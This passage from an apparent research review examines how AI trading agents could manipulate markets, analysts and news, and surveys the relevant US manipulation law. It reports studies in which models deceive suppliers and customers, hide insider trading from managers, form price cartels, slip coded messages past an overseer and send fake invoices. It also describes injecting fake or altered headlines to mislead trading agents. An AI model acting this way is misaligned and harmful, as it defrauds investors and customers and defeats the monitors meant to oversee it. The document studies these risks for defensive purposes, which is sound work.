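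Byrd returned to the subject in *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, a conference paper from November 2025. Other researchers cite it for the same finding, that a learning trader can use a language model to influence others. It is probably a revised version of the February study, so counting the two as independent results would be unwise.

### A pump and dump in ordinary steps

A firm might try to stop an agent from running a pump and dump by checking each order. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on misconduct that the researchers had prompted. Ten agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, traded on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange for 72 rounds. They could create tokens, trade them, and send public or private messages.

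Li and colleagues wrote the scheme into the agents' roles. They told a "whale" with $500,000 to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. They told the promoter to take a position, stir up enthusiasm and sell early. They instructed three retail traders to trust confident messages and rising prices. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would invent the scheme, but it shows that this model would carry it out, choosing the wording and timing itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes frontier models assisting fraud, so regulators can't count on models to refuse.

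In half of the runs, another language model reviewed each financial request before it reached the exchange. The reviewer could allow, flag or block the request, but flagged requests still reached the exchange. It saw the request, the agent's memory and up to five of that agent's earlier messages. It did not see what other agents had written, and it could not flag or block messages.

In one run, the whale launched a token called MOON.

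| Round | Event | Verdict on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whale creates MOON, keeps 35 million tokens and privately asks the promoter for publicity | Flag |
| 2 | The promoter buys MOON, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise and privately plans to exit in round 5 | Flag |
| 2 | A retail trader buys 1.8 million tokens, citing the promoter | Allow |
| 3 | The whale and the promoter each try to sell, and both announce sales | Block, block |
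| 49–52 | The whale tries to sell four more times | Four blocks |
| 53 | The whale tries again, and its holding falls to zero by the end of the round | Flag |

The retail trader's purchase looks innocent unless the reviewer knows who owns most of the token and what the promoter has said in private. The blocks in round 3 were sensible but had no lasting effect. Nothing required the reviewer to treat the whale's request in round 53 as the continuation of a scheme it had already blocked several times.

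Over four runs, the reviewer labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct and blocked 503. It blocked 46 per cent of the requests it labelled as pump and dump, but only 11 per cent of those labelled as coordinated manipulation and none of the 41 labelled as spoofing. A request to sell reveals more about a scheme than a message or a purchase does. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged as possible misconduct would have caught more, but would have stopped nearly half of all requests. Li and colleagues suggest carrying unresolved suspicions forward across repeated attempts, accounts and assets.

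Even so, the reviewer may have limited the damage. In a rising market, the whale's wealth grew by an average of 7 per cent with the reviewer and 47 per cent without it. But each average comes from only two runs, and the whale's results varied widely.

Li and colleagues also did not show that anyone lost money. The retail trader's cash fell from about $8,990 to $4,990 in the round when it bought MOON. In the next round it sold half its tokens and its cash rose to $9,130, so it had recovered its money and still held the other half of the tokens.

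### Sellers who can message one another

Messages can also help agents fix prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market for metal with five sellers and five buyers, most of them run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each seller's cost was $80 per lot and each buyer valued a lot at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Every agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The sellers' instructions were to maximize their company's profit and did not suggest collusion.

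In some sessions the sellers could message one another. In others they also received a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their profit margins were poor. A third change added an overseer that read the messages and could limit them to five characters. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin over $80.

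| Conditions for sellers | Average price | Total profit | Estimated trades (maximum 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and chief executive's note | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, the sellers made more plans to coordinate and their asking prices became more alike. But this attempted collusion was not very successful. Buyers often refused to pay the asking prices, and the average price in completed trades was barely above the competitive level. The sellers' total profit was lower than without messages, though it varied a lot between sessions.

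The chief executive's note had a much larger effect on prices. It told the sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades, so they held out for high prices and sold very little. A seller could respond that way without coordinating with anyone, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. For a trading firm, the result may be more relevant to setting targets than to preventing collusion, because the sellers pursued a high average price at the expense of the company's other goals.

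The overseer reduced coordination when the sellers had no note threatening to decommission them for low margins. After it cut the length of messages, some sellers sent a tilde or a downward arrow, apparently to mean "hold your price" or "lower it". When the sellers faced both the note and the overseer's threat to revoke their licences for collusion, their prices stayed almost as high as with the note alone.

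Repeated selection for profit can make collusion more effective. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which software optimised the agents' prompts. The resulting prompts led to stable tacit collusion, with prices near what a monopolist would charge, and the strategy also worked in new markets. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most could therefore end up rewarding misconduct without retraining a model.

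### Fraud by agents that know more than their customers

Investors often can't tell, even afterwards, whether their financial adviser gave them good advice. Economists call services with this problem, including car repair and medicine, credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests how OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaves as the expert in this kind of market.

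Each customer has a small or a large problem, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and solves both kinds. If the price of the expensive treatment is $8 and a customer has a large problem, an honest expert earns $2. A dishonest expert provides the cheap treatment, charges $8 anyway and earns $6, and the customer still has the problem.

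Erlei and Meub varied the one sentence in the expert's prompt that stated its objective. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which people played the same game. The table covers 16-round markets in which customers could not recognise an expert from earlier rounds or check which treatment they had received.

| Expert | Large problems given the cheap treatment | Expert's average profit per round |
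|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | $2.36 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | $2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 1.7% | −$0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 6.4% | −$0.82 |

GPT-5.1 defrauded customers almost as consistently with no stated objective as when it was instructed to be selfish. This is the clearest case of spontaneous misconduct in these experiments, but the prompt wasn't entirely neutral. The model was instructed to act as a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, and was told that the expert had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem. This wording might lead a model to treat the task as a game and try to maximize its points. People given the same game also cheated most of the time.

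One sentence about fairness eliminated almost all the fraud, which suggests that a firm could prevent much of this behaviour with little effort. It might not want to, because the fair experts made no money (last column), partly as a result of keeping prices low. But when customers could see which treatment they had received, fair experts earned $0.85 per round, slightly more than the $0.69 earned by experts without an objective.

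The customers, also GPT-5.1, did little to discourage fraud. They chose experts mainly by price and didn't work out which treatment the expert had most reason to provide. Being able to recognise an expert who had cheated them made little consistent difference. Benabou and Laroque's advisers had to be truthful most of the time to keep their audience, but an adviser facing customers like these would not have to be.

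### From a stock tip to vending machines

In the best-known early test of spontaneous misconduct in trading, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 usually acted on the tip, and when it did, it rarely told its manager why. Even the firmest instruction against illegal trading did not quite eliminate the behaviour.

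GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and the test is weak evidence of how they would behave. Ren and colleagues describe a later trading simulation, ReguSim, that records what an agent writes separately from the orders it attempts. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not always place compliant orders.

The most detailed record of newer models comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model a simulated vending machine to run for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. The model negotiates with suppliers by email. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the instruction in a February test as "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Misconduct under that instruction is only partly spontaneous, but nobody told the models to lie or fix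 prices.

| Model and month of report in 2026 | Price-fixing | Deception of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Formed a cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models | Little or none |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Started every cartel in five Arena runs | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Proposed and joined price agreements | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, September | None | Yes, all three |

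Futurism reported the February cartel, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an improvement in May, which did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor. It also wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference that large would still arise about one time in ten.

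Opus 5 behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and later moved towards similar agreements anyway. It also broke 11 truces with competitors.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one agreement in that test that collapsed almost immediately. The models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it for breaking the agreement. Management sent a standard reply and never intervened.

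Sol's scheme has the structure of information-based manipulation because Sol made a promise, its rivals acted on that promise, and Sol profited by doing the opposite. The Q-learning agents in Dou and colleagues' market needed long training to develop their strategies, whereas the language models negotiated a price floor by email.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the September results, which were better than earlier ones on collusion but not on honesty. None of the three models colluded, but Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Inventing facts to get a better price is closer than joining a cartel to what a trading agent might do to investors.

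Agents that behaved worse were not reliably more successful. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena. A firm that selects agents by profit would not necessarily select the least honest one, at least in this business.

### How far the misconduct carries over to real markets

Models may behave worse in these tests because they recognise them as simulations, which would make the results too pessimistic. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. But it refused to commit insurance fraud in the same simulations, so it didn't treat everything in them as permitted. Andon Labs speculates that it avoided the offences that are easiest to detect. If so, manipulation that resembles ordinary trading would be among the offences such a model is least likely to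 refuse.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) removes part of the doubt, because the money and the strangers were real. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. However, most of the models were idle for most of the 72 hours, and together they earned nothing.

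None of these businesses had the compliance staff or market surveillance that a trading firm has. Such a firm can also read its agents' reasoning. Fable 5 called one of its plans "technically collusion", which would have been hard for a supervisor to miss. But Ren and colleagues describe a study of pricing agents in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Reading an agent's reasoning will catch some schemes, but a firm can't rule out collusion just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

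Controls outside the model are more dependable than rules in its prompt. In one design that Ren and colleagues describe, the model can only propose a trade, and a separate program with fixed rules checks the agent's permissions before approving it. The designers tried 36 attacks meant to make an agent trade without authorisation. An agent with no such controls accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separated design accepted none, and it approved all eight legitimate trades.

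This design stops trades that an agent isn't permitted to make. It wouldn't stop a permitted sale that completes a pump and dump, and it doesn't check what the agent writes. To control an agent like Byrd's, a firm would have to delay each post until another program had compared it with the agent's holdings and recent orders.

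## Evidence on influencing news, investors and analysts

Unlike the follower in Byrd's simulation, people can check a source, remember who misled them and wait for a second report before they trade. To profit from false or slanted text, an agent would have to mislead investors, or the analysts whose opinions they use, despite these precautions.

### False reports that moved whole markets

Market hoaxes are much older than computers. *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson's (2026) slides on financial stability, describes an 1814 fraud in which a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. Prices in London rose until people discovered the truth.

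On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and falsely reported two explosions in the White House. They sent the message at 1:07 p.m., according to KQED. By 1:10 p.m., the S&P 500 index of large US companies had fallen 0.8 per cent, from about 1,576 to nearly 1,563, Foxman and Phillips reported for Quartz. KQED cites an estimate that this reduced the companies' combined value by $136.5 billion. Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12 p.m., and share prices quickly recovered.

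A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on the morning of 22 May 2023. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent just after 10 a.m. and soon rebounded, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). The local fire department denied the story shortly before 10:30, Kertscher wrote for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so the fall was closer to $100 billion than to the $500 billion given in a newsletter's tweet, which PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduces.

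The largest swing came from a one-line headline on social media on 7 April 2025, which claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the new US tariffs that were driving share prices down. An X account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, passed it on to more than 850,000 followers. Commentators on the television channel CNBC discussed it, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC, according to NPR (2025). The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. and had lost the whole gain by 10:41, according to a Wall Street Journal story on Magzter. The White House called the report "fake news", but PolitiFact notes that Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs two days later.

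The only one of these modern hoaxes involving AI had the smallest effect. The 2013 message came from a news agency's own account. The 2025 headline appeared to be backed by CNBC and Reuters, and it matched what worried investors were hoping for. This fits Danielsson's argument that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock.

The law professor Tom Lin is more worried about the technology itself. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he argues that AI lets people move markets faster and reach more investors, using deepfakes (realistic fabricated media) and automated accounts that spread them. The hoaxes suggest that reach is a bigger danger than realism. A more realistic fake adds little if readers already trust the source, but AI makes it cheap to produce hundreds of fakes and release each one when a particular company's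 investors are nervous.

Quick reversals protect people who don't trade in the meantime, but they don't stop a manipulator from making money. Someone who sold $10 million of shares short before the 2013 message and bought them back at 1:10 p.m. would have made about $80,000. They could then have bought more shares and profited from the recovery, like the investor who trades twice in Van Bommel's model of rumours. A program could easily do this within three minutes, though a person would have very little time. No trading agent is known to have started any of these hoaxes, so they show only that the opportunity exists.

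### A story that nobody could deny

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay titled "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Written as a memo from June 2028, it imagined that AI had replaced so many office workers that unemployment had reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 had fallen by 38 per cent. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 821 points. Shares in IBM fell nearly 13 per cent, the investment firm KKR 9 per cent and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 per cent, according to Linas's newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which puts the essay's readership on X at 16 million.

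The essay was not a hoax. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, pointed out that it clearly stated it was not a prediction. DePorre considered it the main reason for the selling but added that the market was already nervous about AI. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. It would be a mistake to attribute every fall that day to the essay. Citrini's founder said he would not have released it for free if he had known it could affect the market, according to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026).

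In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Radio listeners could check the story by looking outside, but nobody could disprove a scenario about 2028, so there was no equivalent of the correction that ended the 2013 fall after five minutes. The nearest thing was a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune four days after the essay appeared.

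A trading agent that had sold a software company's shares short could exploit this difference. It could invent a story about a data breach, but the company would deny it within the hour. It could instead publish a well-argued scenario in which AI makes the company's product worthless. The scenario would contain no false statement of fact, and the agent could write a slightly different one every day.

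### Programs that read the news

Markets react to headlines so fast partly because trading programs read them. Fabricated news can mislead trading agents built on language models, even though these models, unlike older programs, can judge whether a story makes sense. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested one such agent with fabricated news in a simulator, over 10,000 decisions on 15 shares. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14 per cent for attacks on the agent's control plane, the part of the system that directs what it does. The fake stories worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot separate the two.

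An attacker may be able to mislead trading agents without inventing a story. Ren and colleagues describe a test that altered headlines on a single day by adding hidden text and replacing letters with near-identical characters. The agents' annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7 points. In another test, a rival shifted the agents' pricing by changing how market data was presented, without changing any numbers.

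*Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends checking where each story came from and scaling the checks to the size of the position. Checking the source would have worked in 2013 because the false message never appeared on the Associated Press's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. It could have failed in 2025, when Reuters carried the false headline. A limit on how much an agent can trade on one unconfirmed story would have reduced the damage both times, but it would also reduce some profits when the news is true.

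### Companies that write for machines

A writer who knows how programs score text can aim for a good score without saying anything false. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that US companies do this in the annual and quarterly reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

*Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (NBER, 2020) estimated how many machines read each company's reports by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched documents in batches. These downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 per cent of the total. Companies that expected more machine readers produced reports that were easier for software to process, for example by tagging tables properly.

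The most revealing test compares companies' use of two lists of negative words. For years, researchers and investors had measured a report's tone by counting the words that a Harvard psychology dictionary listed as negative. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a new list designed for financial documents, and many developers built it into their programs. Companies with many machine readers cut back on the words in the new list only after its publication, and their use of the Harvard words showed no such change. If these companies had simply become more cheerful, words from both lists should have become rarer.

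The effect is small. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's share of machine downloads was associated with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the proportion of negative words, or about 50 words in a report of 50,000. In the published *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), the relationship was stronger for companies that had more to gain from a favourable tone, such as those needing outside finance, and for those at lower risk of being sued. Managers at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, where software can analyse their voices.

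These results concern what companies write and say, and don't establish that the programs paid too much for the companies' shares. But in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers warn that this kind of feedback could lead to manipulation. A trading agent that posts online can try a phrase, watch the price and try another a minute later, whereas a company publishes only a few reports a year, and its managers had to wait for someone to publish a word list.

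### Reaching an analyst through the price

A trading agent could influence an analyst by moving the price, planting text for the analyst to find, talking to the analyst, or feeding false material to the analyst's AI assistant.

A trading agent could influence analysts without publishing anything, simply by moving the price. If a share falls by 8 per cent on a day without news, the analyst who covers it will reasonably wonder whether the sellers know something. Jeffery Abarbanell found in 1991 that analysts' earnings forecasts reflected some, but not all, of the information in earlier price changes. This partial response gives analysts some protection against misleading price changes, but it also makes them slow to react to informative ones.

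Analysts also follow one another. Ivo Welch found in 2000 that when one analyst revised a recommendation, it influenced the next two analysts' revisions. Analysts also tended to move towards the consensus, and this tendency was no stronger when the consensus later proved right. An agent might therefore need to sway only one or two analysts, especially if they usually revise early.

A manipulator could sell to an analyst's clients, just as it could to trend-followers. Suppose an agent buys a thinly traded share and raises its price from $10 to $11. An analyst takes the rise as a sign of strong demand and upgrades the share, and the analyst's clients start buying. The agent can then sell to them at $11 or more. No study has traced this whole sequence in a real market. An analyst who checks the company's accounts and finds no improvement may well leave the recommendation unchanged.

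### When employers lean on analysts

Analysts can also be swayed without being deceived. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found in 2003 that, among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. For analysts covering shares their employer had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more.

The best-documented case ended in a settlement between US regulators and large investment banks. During the dot-com boom, banks earned fees by selling companies' shares to the public, and favourable research helped them win and complete that business. Securities Docket's *SEC Obtains Final Consent Judgments Against Top FTX Execs* explains that bankers could influence what analysts said and when they published it. The SEC's chairman at the time said analysts had become "cheerleaders" for their banks' investments.

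The Global Research Analyst Settlement of 2003 and 2004 covered twelve banks (Simpson Thacher, *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Roland (2025) puts it at $875 million in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*. The banks had to separate analysts from bankers, pay for independent research and publish standard disclosures (Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*). In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the remaining terms, and a court granted the banks' request to end them (NYU SEED). A rule from the industry's own regulator, in force since 2015, now covers the same conflicts of interest.

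The settlement shows that professional training and a public reputation did not prevent many analysts from slanting their work when their employers profited from it. It is weaker evidence on whether a stranger, or a stranger's software, could have the same effect, because a stranger can't promote an analyst or cut their bonus. A closer parallel is a firm that both runs a trading agent and publishes research. If the firm lets the agent's positions influence what its analysts write, the agent can affect the research without persuading anyone.

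### Talking to people directly

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model can change a professional analyst's forecast or recommendation by talking to them, or whether a trading agent would do so for profit. The best evidence comes from experiments with the general public.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, of whom 3,309 did a financial task. This group divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then chatted with the model, which had secret instructions to promote one fund, while others read cards that favoured one fund. Everyone then divided the money again.

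The researchers gave two versions of the model the same secret goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent information.

| Outcome | Read cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to favouring the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved much further towards a fund they already favoured | 17% | 42% | 49% |
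| Invested a small real bonus in their choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

The first row covers people who began by favouring the other fund, and the second covers those who began neutral or in favour of the promoted one. The differences between the two versions of the model are small, and only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. Forbidding an agent to lie would therefore remove little of its influence. In a separate task on public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to and in 8.8 per cent when not told to. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

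These percentages probably overstate how much a model could influence an analyst. The funds were fictional, the participants had no prior opinion of them, and they believed they were testing an investment platform. Chatting may also hold people's attention better than reading cards, whether they chat with a model or a person.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a real decision. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, then showed each either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation from an AI. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. For example, if one recommendation put 80 per cent into risky products and the other 30 per cent, the final shares in risky products would differ by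 about 18 percentage points. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference, so people were not responding mainly to the strength of the argument.

Neither experiment gave people much chance to find out that the AI was misleading them, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten questions for money, including trivia and forecasting, while a partner in a chat window argued for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either a person who was paid extra for persuading the participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

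| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Claude's messages were about five times as long as people's, and its frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" may explain part of its success. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, included finance questions. Across all the follow-up's topics, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent.

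Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders, but its advantage shrank by about one point with each question. After participants had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Reputation therefore limits a persuasive model's influence, at least when people can recognise its mistakes.

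Participants in the quiz could sometimes tell at once that an answer was wrong, but an analyst often can't, because a claim about next year's sales may take a year to test. Even honest sources are often mistaken, so an error doesn't prove that a source is dishonest. In Benabou and Laroque's model, these conditions let a dishonest adviser keep misleading investors. On the other hand, analysts know their companies well, can demand documents, and publish under their own names.

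The evidence is also mixed on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite one experiment in which tailored messages were clearly more persuasive, and a larger one in which tailoring had only a small effect but adding facts had a large one. If the larger experiment is right, a trading agent would best influence an analyst by sending many accurate facts and omitting those that weaken its case.

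### The analyst's own assistant

An agent may be able to influence an analyst without contacting them if the analyst relies on software that reads the web, as many now do. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) examined what happened after FactSet, a financial data company, added a language-model assistant to its service in December 2023. The study compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, using 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered.

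After the change, the FactSet reports drew on 26 per cent more sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more methods of analysis. They also appeared sooner after companies announced their earnings. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to the others, mainly among analysts with heavy workloads, such as those revising forecasts for several companies on the same day. A simple machine-learning program given the same information showed no such decline. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information was sound but that the analysts lacked the attention to process it. (They could see only which reports cited FactSet, not who used the assistant, so the comparison is indirect.)

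Losing an assistant can also make forecasts worse. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT. During the ban, Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of foreign analysts covering the same companies. The effect was strongest among analysts whose earlier writing suggested that they relied heavily on AI. In both studies, what assistants supplied affected what analysts published. The results are consistent if assistants help analysts who have time to check the output and overwhelm those who don't.

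Neither study involved false information. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* notes that earlier research had not examined whether the beliefs built into AI tools influence their users' financial decisions. The danger from planted text is therefore an inference from separate findings that false news can mislead language models and that busy analysts struggle to process what their assistants give them.

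Xue and colleagues cite a survey in which 58 per cent of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research and 55 per cent had concerns about its accuracy or bias. AI assistants that draw on audited company data should be harder to mislead than those that search the open web. But an analyst who asks about customer complaints, takeover rumours or the mood among suppliers needs the open web, where an agent can publish anything.

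### Which route an agent would find easiest

Experiments give the strongest support to direct conversation as a way for an agent to influence an analyst, but it is also the riskiest method for the agent's owner, because the analyst can ask who is writing, keep the messages and hand them to a regulator. Trying to influence the analyst by moving the price leaves no messages, but the analyst may not respond to the price change.

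Planted text is easy to produce, and an analyst who would ignore it on an anonymous website can still receive it through an AI assistant. One planted story could also reach analysts at many firms at once. Danielsson expects most financial institutions to run the same few AI models and buy data from the same few suppliers, so if one firm's assistant relays a false story as fact, assistants at rival firms might too. The analysts would then appear to have reached the same view independently.

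Good source checking has to detect when outlets that seem to agree are repeating the same claim. During the tariff hoax, an assistant looking for a second source would have found both CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters was only repeating CNBC. Tracing each report to its origin would have led the assistant to a single unconfirmed headline.

Lin suggests that regulators run stress tests to see how financial firms react to inaccurate data created by AI. A firm could similarly test its research department's checks by planting harmless false items in a closed copy of the news, giving analysts their usual assistants and deadlines, and counting how many items reach a draft report. This would also provide direct evidence on professional analysts, which is currently missing.

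## What manipulation law requires when software makes the decision

The United States and the European Union both ban market manipulation, but most US offences require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. The main EU definition, which the United Kingdom kept when it left, depends on whether the trading was likely to mislead people or distort the price. If a trading agent chooses its trades from a table of payoff estimates, the table contains nothing that a court would recognise as an intention, so the same strategy could be illegal in the EU but legal in the US.

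### The guilty mind in US law

In the US, the SEC oversees shares and other securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and most swaps, which are contracts whose payments depend on a price or rate.

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act (US Code, *Commerce and Trade*, govinfo) bans a series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading, if the trader's purpose is to induce other people to buy or sell. This fits a pump and dump well, because that scheme depends on other people buying.

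Section 10(b) of the same act is broader and bans manipulative or deceptive devices that break the SEC's rules. The most important of those rules, Rule 10b-5, covers schemes to defraud, false statements about important facts, and half-truths. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough for liability, because the word "manipulative" implies deliberate conduct. The Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but the federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that it is.

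The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) introduced two similar rules for futures, swaps and commodities. One of them, Rule 180.1, bans fraud and fraud-based manipulation, whether intentional or reckless. People are reckless if they fall so far short of ordinary care that it is hard to believe they didn't know what they were doing. The CFTC doesn't have to prove that they knew, or that the price moved. Honest mistakes and negligence don't violate the rule.

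Rule 180.2 covers price manipulation without fraud and is much harder to prove. The CFTC must show that the accused could influence the price, caused a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, and specifically intended to do so. Recklessness is not enough. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition Against Manipulation* still listed both rules in July 2026.

Congress also banned three disruptive practices on futures and swaps exchanges, which the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains. Each requires a different state of mind.

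| US rule | Conduct | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Section 9(a)(2) | Trades that move a security's price or create active trading | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Fraud and manipulation in securities | Intent or, in the appeals courts, recklessness |
| Rule 180.1 | Fraud and fraud-based manipulation in futures, swaps and commodities | Intent or recklessness |
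| Rule 180.2 | Creating an artificial price in those markets | Specific intent |
| Spoofing ban | Placing orders and cancelling them before they trade | Intent to cancel when placing the order |
| Closing-period ban | Disorderly trading while a settlement price is being set | Intent or recklessness |
| Ban on violating bids and offers | Buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid | None |

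The ban in the last row shows that Congress can prohibit a trading practice without requiring scienter. But that ban doesn't apply where the exchange's software automatically matches orders at the best price, so it will rarely affect a trading agent.

### Whether real trades can be manipulation

US courts disagree about whether buying shares is illegal just because the buyer's only purpose is to push the price up, if the buyer pays the market price with their own money and doesn't lie to anyone.

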